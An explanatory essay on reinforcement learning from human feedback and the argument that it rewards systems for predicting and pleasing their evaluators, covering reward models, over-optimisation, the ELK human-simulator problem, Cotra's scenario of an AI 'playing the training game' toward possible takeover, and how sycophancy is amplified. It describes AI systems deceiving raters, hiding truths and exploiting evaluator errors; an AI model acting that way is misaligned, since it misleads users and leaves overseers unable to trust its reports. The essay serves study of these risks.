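# Training on human feedback as pressure to model the evaluator

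## How human feedback trains an AI system, and what it means to model the evaluator

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare or score the outputs, and training makes the ones they favour more likely. Developers use the method to turn language models, which initially predict the next word in a text, into assistants that follow instructions. It suits tasks that people find easier to judge than to specify. Most people can say which of two answers they prefer, for example, but hardly anyone could write a formula for a helpful answer.

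The same feature worries some AI safety researchers. Training relies on scores based on an evaluator's judgement, which can be mistaken. When the evaluator is inclined to favour a false answer, that answer scores higher than the true one. According to one argument, this kind of training therefore favours systems that contain a model of the people who judge them. Assessing the argument requires understanding what happens in training and what "model" means here.

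### From a rater's choice to a trained policy

The present form of the procedure dates from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which used it to train simulated robots and systems that play Atari video games. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the clip that showed the better behaviour. A neural network fitted to those choices then supplied the reward for ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and training strengthens the ones that earn more reward. Earlier groups had trained systems on human ratings and rankings, mostly on much simpler tasks. The 2017 version needed little human time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a plain-language account of the work, describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements,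 which took less than an hour to give.

Language models go through the same steps. Suppose a user writes that they salt their pasta water to make it boil faster, and asks how much salt to use. The model produces two replies. Reply A explains that salt slightly raises the boiling point, so the water won't boil faster, and suggests ten grams per litre for taste. Reply B praises the trick and suggests a tablespoon per litre. A rater, a person who scores or compares outputs, reads both and picks one. The training data gains an entry containing the prompt, the two replies and the choice, but not the rater's reasons or any check of the chemistry.

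A single choice carries little information, so developers collect many. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine replies at a time, on a set of some 33,000 prompts. On these rankings they trained a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and a reply and outputs a single number. Fitting adjusts the numbers until the differences between them match the raters' choices as closely as possible. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two pasta replies, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

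P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 0.5 gives 62% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Christiano and colleagues, who used the same rule for their video clips, compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives each player's chance of winning.

Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predict people's choices. The models matched the choices of the raters who had supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, about as often as those raters agreed with one another (72.6%). For raters whose choices were not used in training, the figure was 69.6%. Much of what a reward model learns from one set of raters therefore applies to another, but within limits. Ouyang and colleagues describe their result as alignment with the stated preferences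 of a specific group, mostly their own contractors and researchers.

The last step changes the language model itself. Reinforcement learning has a name for the system in training, the policy: a rule that turns inputs into outputs, here prompts into replies. The policy writes replies to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring replies become more probable. No person needs to read these replies. To stop the policy from wandering too far, developers subtract a penalty for departing from the starting model. In the form that Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used, the full reward is

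R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is the reply, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives that reply, ρ(y|x) is the probability that the starting model would have given it, and β sets how heavily departures from the starting model are penalized. A reply that has become ten times as likely as at the start incurs a penalty of 2.3β. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model without the penalty to continue stories cheerfully, it ended up producing strings such as "easily easily easily!"

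Optimisation pressure is how strongly training pushes a policy towards high scores. More training or a weaker penalty increases it. Its effect is easier to see in the simpler case of choosing between replies by score. The higher-scoring of two replies is probably the better one, but when the top reply is chosen from ten thousand, its score is much more likely to overstate its quality, because there are many more replies that the scorer could have overrated.

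Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, measured the effect on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained several policies against one reward model, each with a different penalty strength, and asked raters to compare the policies' summaries with summaries written by people. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, raters liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with the raters' preferences. One over-optimised summary, of a post by a man who wants to learn gymnastics, begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby".

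In that experiment, the raters could see that the summaries were bad, but the reward model, an imperfect model of their preferences, gave them high scores anyway. New comparisons can correct this kind of error, and developers do collect them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in production as an ongoing process in which preference data and reward models keep changing. Errors the raters themselves make are harder to remove. If most raters believe that salt makes water boil faster, another round of comparisons will teach the reward model the same mistake again.

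Human comparisons are now one of several sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists two others in current use: verifiable rewards, which a program computes, for instance by checking an answer against a known solution, and rubrics, which are written criteria that an AI judge applies to each reply, giving a form of AI feedback. People still provide feedback too, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026) includes "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers. Some developers train without a separate reward model, for example by using direct preference optimisation, which, as *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) explains, trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves. Here, "evaluator" means whatever assigns the score used in training, whether a person, an AI judge or a program.

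### Approval and actual preferences

A rater who believes the myth about salt will probably choose reply B. The same rater would probably choose the truth about boiling water over a pleasant falsehood if asked which they would rather hear. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, 2019) draws a distinction that fits this case, between actual preferences and procedures for evaluating them. Actual preferences are what people want upon reflection, and people may not have full access to them. The procedures are stand-ins, such as approval, or what looks good to someone with limited information and time to think.

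*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) points out that RLHF trains the reward model on human approval as a stand-in, because there is no ground-truth rating of what is desirable. For a related reason, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, prefer to call the reward model a target for optimisation rather than an accurate representation of human values.

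Approval can still be a good guide. People often approve of what they want, and training on their approval can make a system more truthful. On a test built around common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, its base model. In tasks where the answer should have come only from a supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. Developers can also bring raters' approval closer to what they want. Stiennon and colleagues gave their raters detailed instructions and regular feedback, and the raters then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other. The worry is about the cases where approval still differs from what people want, and what happens to them under strong optimisation pressure.

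Kumar and Garrabrant use "human model" broadly. It covers any model grounded in expressions of human values, such as stated preferences, observed behaviour or approval, and also models that imitate other aspects of human thought or conduct. Their example is a machine-learning model that accurately predicts whether people approve of a described outcome. A reward model closely fits that description, so a standard RLHF system includes a human model by design.

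Kumar and Garrabrant fear that a system trained on human approval will overfit to it, and they compare this to teaching to the test. A test score is a fair measure of what a student knows if the student studied the material, but if the student studied past papers, it measures skill at passing tests, and higher scores become less informative about knowledge of the material. Human inspection of such a system's work is then no longer an independent audit. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that avoiding human models would not entirely remove the problem, because people reject or debug systems whose outputs look wrong to them, which also selects for outputs that look right. They consider this pressure weaker because it acts only between versions of a system, while the pressure from training on approval acts throughout the training run.

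### Three strengths of "modelling the evaluator"

The reward model is built to model humans. It is harder to tell whether the policy, the network that writes the replies, also comes to model its evaluator, partly because "model the evaluator" can mean three things, some much stronger than others.

Three students write essays for an examiner who gives higher marks to those that open with a definition. Ana opens every essay that way. She formed the habit over years in which such essays earned better marks, and she has never wondered why. Bashir has read the examiner's published reviews and can say exactly what she likes, but he writes as he always has. Carla also knows the examiner's tastes, and she writes to suit them. If she heard that a different examiner with other tastes would be marking her essay, she would open it differently.

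Ana's essays show fit, which is behaviour shaped to the evaluator's judgements. Bashir has a representation, which in an AI system would be an internal encoding from which one could predict those judgements. Carla uses her representation, meaning that her behaviour depends on what she knows about the examiner.

Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. Outputs alone can establish fit. For example, Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 human comparisons to train a summarisation policy, which became what they call a "smart copier". It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles, though it skipped greetings and other preamble. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of the Reddit comparisons and 84% of the news comparisons.

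Ziegler and colleagues suggest two reasons for the copying. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and the instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. Checking for copied sentences is also quick, so raters in a hurry may have relied on it. The first explanation is fairly benign, and when the researchers checked 30 summaries from each source, they found 26 accurate on Reddit and 29 on news, far more than for the models that paraphrased. Under either explanation, training had fitted the policy's behaviour to its raters, including any shortcuts they took. The experiment gives no evidence about what the network encoded, because a policy in Ana's position, with a habit that training had strengthened and no information about raters, could have written the same summaries.

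To show that a network represents the evaluator, researchers have to look inside it. They can train a simple classifier, known as a probe, to predict the evaluator's verdicts from the network's internal activity. Even if the probe succeeds, the information it uses may not have come from feedback training. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing before that training begins, and Kumar and Garrabrant expect a system trained on human text to be much more likely to develop models of humans than one trained in a computer-generated world. A fair test of what feedback adds would therefore compare the network before and after feedback training.

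To establish that a system uses the information it encodes about the evaluator, a researcher has to intervene. The researcher changes the encoding, or the information the system has about its grader, keeps the task the same, and checks whether the output changes as Carla's essay would.

Evidence for a weaker sense does not establish a stronger one. The copied summaries show that a policy suited its raters, but not that it encoded anything about them. Even if a probe recovers the raters' verdicts, the policy's replies may not depend on that information. The difference also affects how easily errors can be caught. A policy like Ana carries the same bad habit into every task, so a more careful rater who checks a sample of its work has a good chance of finding it. A policy like Carla could give the careful rater sound answers while still giving the careless rater whatever that rater accepts,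 so the careful rater's check could miss the errors.

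## The argument that rewarding approval favours predicting the rater

The argument that feedback training builds in a model of the evaluator extends the case of the salted pasta water to everything a rater might get wrong. It rests on five premises:

1. The score reports the evaluator's approval, not whether an output is true or good.
2. Approval and truth sometimes differ.
3. Training favours whatever raises the score.
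4. Across varied cases, predicting the rater's judgement earns the highest score.
5. The system has the knowledge to predict the rater, and training finds a policy that uses it.

If all five hold, training on approval favours a rater-predicting policy, one that outputs what the rater would accept, over a policy that reports the truth. Raters are usually right, so the two policies give the same answer to most questions. A developer who reads ordinary replies may not notice which one training has produced.

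Premise 1 holds even when raters check answers, because the truth still affects the score only through what the evaluator detects. Developers can tie the score more closely to the truth by hiring experts, giving them time to look up facts, or supplying an answer key. But a rater who cannot tell a sound proof from one with a hidden gap will give both the same marks. If answers are scored against a key, the key becomes the evaluator, and how much that helps depends on whether the task has answers that a key can contain.

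Developers might get round premise 2 by training only on questions that people answer reliably, but they would have to exclude the questions that they and their raters both get wrong. Those are hard to recognise because the developers believe the wrong answers themselves. Ajeya Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, asks readers to imagine the Catholic Church training an AI system in the 1400s. If the system discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably earn more reward by hiding the discovery than by reporting it. Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, expects today's developers to have similar blind spots.

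Premise 3 needs a qualification. Training starts from a language model and changes it in many small steps, with a penalty for moving far from the starting point. It doesn't compare every possible policy, so an honest one might survive even though another would score slightly higher. Cotra thinks it unwise to count on this. She argues that a method strong enough to produce very capable systems probably won't fall short in just the way that would suit its developers. Her reply is most convincing where dishonesty earns more reward consistently and by a clear margin. When the margin is small, its effect on the policy depends on the penalty and the length of training.

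### When predicting the rater pays

To examine premise 4, suppose a policy answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and earns a point each time the rater marks its answer as correct. The rater judges 900 of the questions correctly. A truthful policy that knows every answer earns 900 points, because the rater wrongly marks its other 100 answers as incorrect.

A second policy has the same answers available and can also detect some of the rater's mistakes. It gives the true answer unless it flags the rater as probably wrong on a question, in which case it gives the false answer. It correctly flags 60 of the rater's 100 errors and wrongly flags 10 questions the rater has right.

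| | Questions | Points for the truthful policy | Points for the policy that flags errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater right, no flag | 890 | 890 | 890 |
| Rater right, false alarm | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Rater wrong, error caught | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Rater wrong, error missed | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 950 |

The second policy earns 50 more points while giving 70 more false answers. In general, let e be the share of questions the rater gets wrong, h the share of those errors that the policy flags, and f the share of the rater's correct judgements that it flags by mistake. The average gain per question over the truthful policy is

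G = e·h − (1 − e)·f

In the example this is 0.06 − 0.01 = 0.05, or 50 points in 1,000. As e falls to zero, the first term disappears and only the loss from false alarms remains, so the policy does best by flagging nothing, which gains nothing. The gain also vanishes when nobody can predict the rater's errors. The policy then flags errors and correct judgements at the same rate, so h equals f and the formula becomes G = f(2e − 1). This is negative for any rater who is right more than half the time, so the policy again does best by flagging nothing.

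Between these extremes, giving the false answer raises expected approval only when the rater is more likely to be wrong than right about that question. In the example, 60 of the 70 flagged questions (86%) are real rater errors. If a more careful rater gets 990 questions right and the policy's hit and false-alarm rates stay the same, the policy catches 6 of the 10 errors but raises 11 false alarms, so it scores 5 points lower than the truthful policy. Better raters can therefore remove the gain, unless the policy also becomes better at predicting them.

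One objection to premise 4, suggested by these results, is that many human errors are slips of attention that no policy could predict. Raters also often disagree with each other, as InstructGPT's did, so a policy without information about who will judge its answer can benefit only from errors that most raters share.

But people share many errors. Cotra notes that they tend to like quick fixes with hidden drawbacks, to spend too little on preventing rare disasters, and to overlook harms that affect many people slightly. A reward model fitted to thousands of judgements averages out random errors, but these shared biases remain in its scores. The example also favours the truthful policy by assuming that it knows every answer. On a question nobody has settled, the rater's opinion may be easier to predict than the truth.

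### The direct translator and the human simulator

The contrast between honest answering and predicting a person's answer comes largely from Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2017 RLHF paper. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano (2021) imagines an AI system that learns both to make money for its owner and to answer questions, such as why Alice has just wired $1,000 into the owner's account. People write the training answers, but only for questions they can answer reliably. The owner hopes the system will pass on everything it has learned. For example, if it bought a stock because it expected a merger, it should say so.

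Christiano calls honest answering the intended policy. The same training data also fits a rater-predicting policy, which gives the answer it predicts a person would give. He calls this the instrumental policy because it answers well only as a means to a good score. The two policies' replies are indistinguishable on questions that people can answer, but differ on questions that people would get wrong, which are the ones where the owner most needs help.

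*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) develops the contrast into a detailed thought experiment in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, takes in camera footage and a planned sequence of actions by the vault's machinery, and predicts what the camera will show next. People watch the predicted footage and approve the plans that seem to keep the diamond safe.

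Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a fake scene. To predict that scene correctly, the predictor must somehow account for the tampering. The designers therefore add a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train the reporter on simple cases where people are sure what happened.

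Two different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's model of the world into human terms. For example, if the predictor keeps track of what occupies each point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond and reports where it is. The human simulator uses only the footage and the actions to predict what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer. After a well-disguised theft, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe.

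A single wrong answer in the training data favours the human simulator, because the simulator reproduces the mistake and the translator does not. Removing every mistake only makes the two score equally, and the outcome then depends on which kind of solution training tends to find. So even a developer who got round premise 2 would have no guarantee of an honest model.

### Why predicting a person may be the simpler solution

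Many people expect training to favour honesty in such a tie because honesty seems simpler. A system that already has the answer only has to report it, whereas the human simulator has to work out what someone else would think. Christiano takes this hope seriously and says a large fraction of the optimistic machine-learning researchers he has talked to share some version of it.

His main doubt is that the system may already have learned to model people for other purposes. A system that trades on financial markets has to predict how people will react to news, so it already contains a model of people. Predicting its owner's answers takes little more than applying that model to a new question. Answering honestly may require an additional component that translates the system's internal description of the world into words a person would understand. If training favours solutions that need the fewest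 additions, it could favour reusing the model of people over answering honestly.

In *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* (2021), Christiano argues that prediction might be simpler even for a system that has no human model to reuse. Let q be a question and ω (omega) the available observations, such as a video. A person has beliefs P about which courses of events s are likely, and a rule O for what each course of events would look like on camera. The AI system has its own versions, P′, s′ and O′, which may divide up the world quite differently. The two ways of answering are

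HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

The function Answer turns beliefs held in human terms into a reply. To copy a person, the system needs that person's P and O to work out what they would conclude from the video. To answer honestly, it draws its own conclusions and needs the dictionary c to translate them into human terms.

Christiano gives a reason to think that c could be the larger of the two. People may form their picture of the world by looking for simple models that fit what they observe, which would make P fairly compact. Nothing similar keeps a dictionary between two unrelated descriptions short. For example, a system that classified plants by an unfamiliar scheme would need a long list of rules just to count the trees in a garden. Christiano calls the argument shaky and says he does not think human cognition really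 works the way his equations describe.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu looked for ways to make training favour the translator. A penalty on complexity works when the predictor is small, because the simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning. But as the predictor grows, that model stays the same size while the translator's dictionary gets longer, so for a large enough predictor the penalty favours the simulator. They are more hopeful about a penalty on computing time, because the translator can reuse conclusions that the predictor has already reached. This penalty fails if imitating the human reasoning needed for the training questions takes little computing time.

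The Alignment Research Center later offered prizes for new proposals. Its *ELK prize results* page discusses one that rewards reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator gives the same answers whenever the footage is the same, so this reward should disfavour it. But the simulator could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that fit the footage, which would make its answers vary without making them more honest.

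These counterexamples support the claim that a good score does not guarantee an honest policy, but they give no estimate of how often training would produce a human simulator. Christiano, Cotra and Xu were looking for training methods that work in the worst case, so they counted a method as having failed if they could describe one plausible system for which it fails, however unlikely that system is. They also doubted that the problem was fundamental, and Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

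### Playing the training game

A human simulator needs to predict what people believe, but it needs no information about its own training. In Cotra's version, the system understands its training and acts on that understanding. She imagines a company, Magma, that uses human feedback on a wide range of tasks to train a model called Alex until it can do scientific research by itself. Magma is racing to build the most powerful model it can and takes only basic safety measures. Cotra concludes that an AI takeover is more likely than not under these conditions. Her account of Alex's training bears directly on premises 4 and 5 and does not depend on that conclusion.

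Cotra expects Alex to "play the training game", making its behaviour look as good as possible to the people who score it and knowingly disregarding their intentions wherever that earns more reward. Besides affirming its evaluators' false beliefs, Alex could appear more hardworking than it is, express the political opinions they favour, or focus on the parts of a task that they can easily measure.

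Premise 5 requires knowledge of the evaluators, and Cotra thinks Alex would have plenty. Feedback reveals what raters look for and what they fail to notice. Magma's staff would probably tell Alex that it is a machine-learning model, since that makes it a better assistant. A model that does machine-learning research must also understand how people train such models. Cotra compares Alex to a literature student who is well aware of how a professor's politics affect marks.

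One response is to hire more thoughtful raters. Cotra agrees that this would improve Alex's behaviour in everyday cases, but says Alex would still do best by catering to the new raters' biases. She argues that honesty can do as well as playing the training game only if training contains no situation in which Alex could recognise that dishonesty would be rewarded more. If even a few such situations remain, the best strategy is to behave well while watching for chances to benefit from dishonesty.

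That conclusion depends on how well the system can tell when the rater will make an error. In the 1,000-question example, the policy that gained 50 points from a rater with 100 errors lost 5 points when the rater made only 10, because it lost more from false alarms than it gained from real errors. A more discerning policy would have flagged only the clearest cases and gained points overall. Cotra's reasoning is strong for the very capable systems she has in mind, but a weaker system may not gain from pursuing a few scattered rater errors.

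Cotra also defines "incentivized" narrowly, to mean that playing the training game would earn more reward than other patterns of behaviour. She treats whether training would find that pattern as a separate question. She believes it would, but most of her examples concern which behaviour earns the most reward, which is the subject of premise 4. The argument therefore depends mainly on the second half of premise 5.

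### Reward can shape habits without becoming a goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), AI safety researcher Alex Turner disputes the inference that a system will pursue whatever earns it reward. Turner argues that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, but need not become the system's goal. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens what the robot's network was doing at the time, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the network wasn't computing anything about the button, the press doesn't make it more likely to seek the button.

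A common response is that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, so it should produce systems that try to get reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet people do not organise their lives around maximising it. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever goes along with it. If a system earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as for getting reward.

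Turner's example works because the goal, the red object and the reward always coincide, whereas truth and approval differ on 100 of the 1,000 questions. On those, a policy that follows approval earns points that a truthful one misses, so training can favour one over the other. But the reward does not distinguish between different ways of earning the same 950 points. A policy might earn them through a collection of habits, such as repeating popular cooking myths, sounding confident and praising the user's plans, much like Ana, the student who wrote from habit. Turner's objection therefore does not count against fit, but it does mean that we cannot infer representation or use from fit.

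*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes the same gap explicit. It describes how to estimate how strongly training selects for a pattern of thinking inside a system. One first works out which actions the pattern would lead to, and then how far those actions cause the pattern to keep its influence on the system after training. By this method, a set of habits, a model of the rater and a desire for reward are equally fit if they lead to the same answers, so something other than the score has to determine which of them the system ends up with.

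Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes reward-seeking as a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that requires no unnecessary reasoning about means and ends, but adds that the same two features make several similar motives plausible. According to *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, systems that behave almost identically in training can produce radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on their motives. The post also concedes that the behavioral selection model leaves out how a system's motives might change as it reflects on them.

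The variety of training tasks may be a better reason to expect a policy to model the rater. Training can build a habit around a mistake that raters make thousands of times, but hardly around one they make once. A policy with general knowledge of what people believe could handle the rare mistake too, and so earn points that a set of habits would miss. A broader range of tasks offers more such points. Turner similarly allows that many different tasks might each strengthen reasoning about reward, while each task-specific skill is strengthened only in its own setting. But Turner adds that the same training selects equally hard for simply doing the tasks.

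Turner's essay covers only training methods that directly raise the probability of rewarded actions, without a separate model of how the world will respond, and it leaves open what changes when training starts from a language model. This gap matters because the robot had no thoughts about the button for reward to strengthen, whereas a language model has already learned about exams, raters and reward before feedback training begins. Turner has since accepted this point and now considers reward-directed systems more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce them spontaneously. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained systems reason about their graders.

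Christiano's worry still applies even if Turner is right about goals. Turner counts a system as a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. A human simulator might have no such preference. It could answer questions as a person would, out of something like habit, and still report that the stolen diamond is safe.

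### Hiding information about people

If the rater-predicting policy depends on knowledge of people, developers could try to withhold that knowledge. Kumar and Garrabrant, whose essay set out the general case for caution about human models, want more work on useful systems that don't use such models. In their example, a system designs a city's transport network, and people could check its designs more independently if it had no model of what they approve of.

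A system without such a model would be hard to build and hard to use. A transport network exists to carry people, so working on one requires facts about them, and Kumar and Garrabrant note that even abstract puzzles carry some information about whoever designed them. Today's assistants learn from human writing, so developers who wanted to avoid such a model would have to give up the main source of the assistants' abilities. Cotra similarly argues that censoring everything from which Alex could work out its situation would drastically reduce its economic value.

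Christiano has considered the same proposal as a defence against the rater-predicting policy. He grants that a system with no information about people would have no human model to reuse, but he expects some information to leak. The things people make show how they think and which concepts come naturally to them, and a system could use these clues to predict their answers. The training answers also reveal a great deal about how people describe the world, and a system could learn to produce HumanAnswer from those alone.

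He also distrusts secrecy as a safeguard, because it depends on keeping a fixed set of facts from a system that keeps getting better at inference. Developers could test for leaks by training a second network, an adversary, to extract facts about people from the system's internal states. But the test works only if the adversary doesn't already know those facts and can't learn them independently. Developers could limit its time or computing power to prevent this, but then the system might hold the information in a form too obscure for the adversary to read. Christiano would rather have methods that work even when the system has a good model of people and of its own training.

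Nor would ignorance of people prevent fit, since habits like Ana's need no information about raters.

Christiano is more hopeful about making the training process itself hard to predict by having other AI systems take part in it. He compares this to keeping a cryptographic key secret rather than hiding how the lock works. Random spot checks are a simpler form of a similar idea, since even a policy that can predict everything else about the raters can't predict which of its answers will be checked. Suppose a careful rater who is always right replaces the ordinary rater on a random share of the 1,000 questions. For the policy that flags 70 questions, honesty scores better once that share reaches about 42%. If the policy also loses ten points for each false answer the careful rater catches, about 6% is enough. The calculation assumes that someone can judge those 70 questions correctly, which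 nobody can do when a theft is too well disguised to detect.

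## How a small rater bias grows during training

Raters who only slightly prefer agreement can end up training a policy that agrees most of the time. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this happens and how far it goes. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user who needs correction, and they focus on users who hold a false belief. Premise 3 of the argument was that training favours whatever raises the score. Their derivation shows how much more common each kind of reply becomes.

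In the example of the user who salts pasta water, suppose that before reinforcement learning the policy endorses the myth in 30% of its replies and corrects it in the other 70%. Raters who see one reply of each kind pick the agreeing one 60% of the time. Under the rule that links score differences to choices, a 60% preference corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. For simplicity, let every agreeing reply score 0.41 and every correction score 0.

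### From a reward gap to a changed policy

For each prompt x, training looks for the policy π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − (1/β) × average of log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

Both averages are over the policy's own replies y, and ρ is the starting policy. Ziegler and colleagues used the same penalised reward, but their β was the strength of the penalty. Here β is one divided by that strength, so a larger β means more optimisation pressure.

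At the best policy, no small shift of probability from one reply to another can raise the total. That requires r − (1/β) log(π/ρ) to have the same value for every reply, and solving for π gives

π(y|x) = ρ(y|x) × e^(β r(x, y)) / Z

Training multiplies each reply's starting probability by an exponential weight, then divides by Z, the average weight over the starting policy's replies, so that the new probabilities add up to one.

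In the example, an agreeing reply has weight 1.5^β and a correction has weight 1. At β = 1, the 0.30 share for agreement becomes 0.45 and the 0.70 share for correction stays the same. Dividing by their sum, 1.15, gives 39% agreement. The table continues the calculation and also shows the opposite case, where raters pick the correction 60% of the time.

| β | Agreement if 60% of choices favour agreeing | Agreement if 60% of choices favour correcting |
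|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 39% | 22% |
| 2 | 49% | 16% |
| 5 | 76% | 5% |
| 10 | 96% | 1% |

The raters are equally biased in the first and last rows. The policy agrees more often because each extra unit of β multiplies the odds of agreement by another factor of 1.5.

This happens even though the reward model in the example has learned the raters' preferences perfectly. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, had already pointed out that an accurate reward model does not prevent exaggeration. If 51% of raters prefer one reply and 49% the other, a policy that maximises reward with no penalty always gives the majority's choice. The usual penalty reduces this exaggeration, but it also pulls the policy towards the starting model's biases. They propose a different penalty that makes the policy match the raters' proportions.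 With only two possible replies to the pasta question, that policy would agree 60% of the time, so the method would remove the exaggeration but keep the raters' bias.

### Which behaviours become more common

The same reweighting applies to any behaviour, such as hedging or using bullet points. Let g be 1 for a reply that shows the behaviour and 0 for one that doesn't, and let w be the reply's weight, e^(βr). Shapira and colleagues prove that

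new frequency − old frequency = Cov(g, w) / Z

The covariance, Cov(g, w), is the average of g × w minus the product of the averages of g and w, with all averages taken over the starting policy's replies. It is positive when replies that show the behaviour have higher weights, on average, than replies that don't. The new frequency is the average of g × w divided by Z, the old frequency is the average of g, and Z is the average of w, so subtracting the old frequency from the new one gives Cov(g, w)/Z. In the example at β = 1, the average of g × w is 0.45 and the product of the averages is 0.3 × 1.15 = 0.345, so the covariance is 0.105. Dividing by 1.15 gives the rise of 9 percentage points.

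A behaviour becomes more common exactly when this covariance is positive, and less common when it is negative. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that the result therefore does not show that RLHF always increases sycophancy. When raters favour corrections, the policy becomes more honest under pressure.

For a behaviour that a reply either shows or doesn't, the change can also take the form

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

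where p is the old frequency, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of replies with and without the behaviour. The factor p(1 − p) is tiny when the starting policy almost always corrects the user, and Shapira and colleagues write that this effectively eliminates the amplification. Under strong pressure the protection wears off. With the same 60% preference, a policy that starts by agreeing 1% of the time reaches only 1.5% at β = 1, but 7% at β = 5 and 37% at β = 10. A policy that never agrees stays at zero, because training of this idealised kind can only reweight replies that the policy might already give.

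The starting policy's existing behaviour therefore matters a good deal. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models, some before and some after post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Every model that had only learned to predict text already shifted towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and shifted further when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable source. This gives feedback training something to amplify. The tendency to drop an answer when the user objects was largely absent from these models but present in every post-trained version. A strong tilt during feedback training could have amplified this rare behaviour, but it could also have come from an earlier stage of post-training, in which the model imitates example replies. The derivation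 starts after that stage.

When pressure is weak, the condition becomes simpler. For small β, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the change is approximately

β × p(1 − p) × (mean reward of agreeing replies − mean reward of correcting replies)

The difference in brackets is the reward tilt, which is how much higher the reward model scores agreeing replies than correcting ones on the same prompt. So under light optimisation, sycophancy rises on a prompt if agreeing replies have the higher mean reward. At β = 0.1, the approximation gives a rise of 0.85 percentage points in the example, and the exact formula gives 0.86.

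### From raters' choices to reward tilt

To trace the tilt back to the raters, Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, in which one reply agrees with the user and the other corrects. Comparisons between two agreeing replies show which kind of agreement raters like better, but they can't lift agreeing replies as a group above corrections. If P is the chance that raters choose the agreeing reply in a mixed pair, the bias statistic is

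B = average of ln( P / (1 − P) ) over mixed pairs

Each term is the log-odds of choosing agreement. With unlimited data, a reward model sets each pair's score difference equal to those log-odds, if a single set of scores can reproduce all the choices. Averaging over pairs then makes B equal to the tilt. In the pasta example, both are ln 1.5.

Because B averages log-odds, it can be negative even when agreeing replies win most of their comparisons with corrections. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so grovelling that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing replies then win 54% of these comparisons overall. But a 1% chance has log-odds of −4.6, which pulls the average down to −0.09, so very light optimisation makes the policy agree slightly less. At β = 1 the effect has reversed, and agreement rises from 30% to 37% because the grovelling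 replies have lost nearly all their weight and the ordinary agreeing ones have gained.

Shapira and colleagues construct a reversal in the other direction, where agreeing replies score higher on average but a few corrections score so well that they dominate under strong optimisation. Beyond light optimisation, the outcome depends more on the highest-scoring replies of each kind than on the averages.

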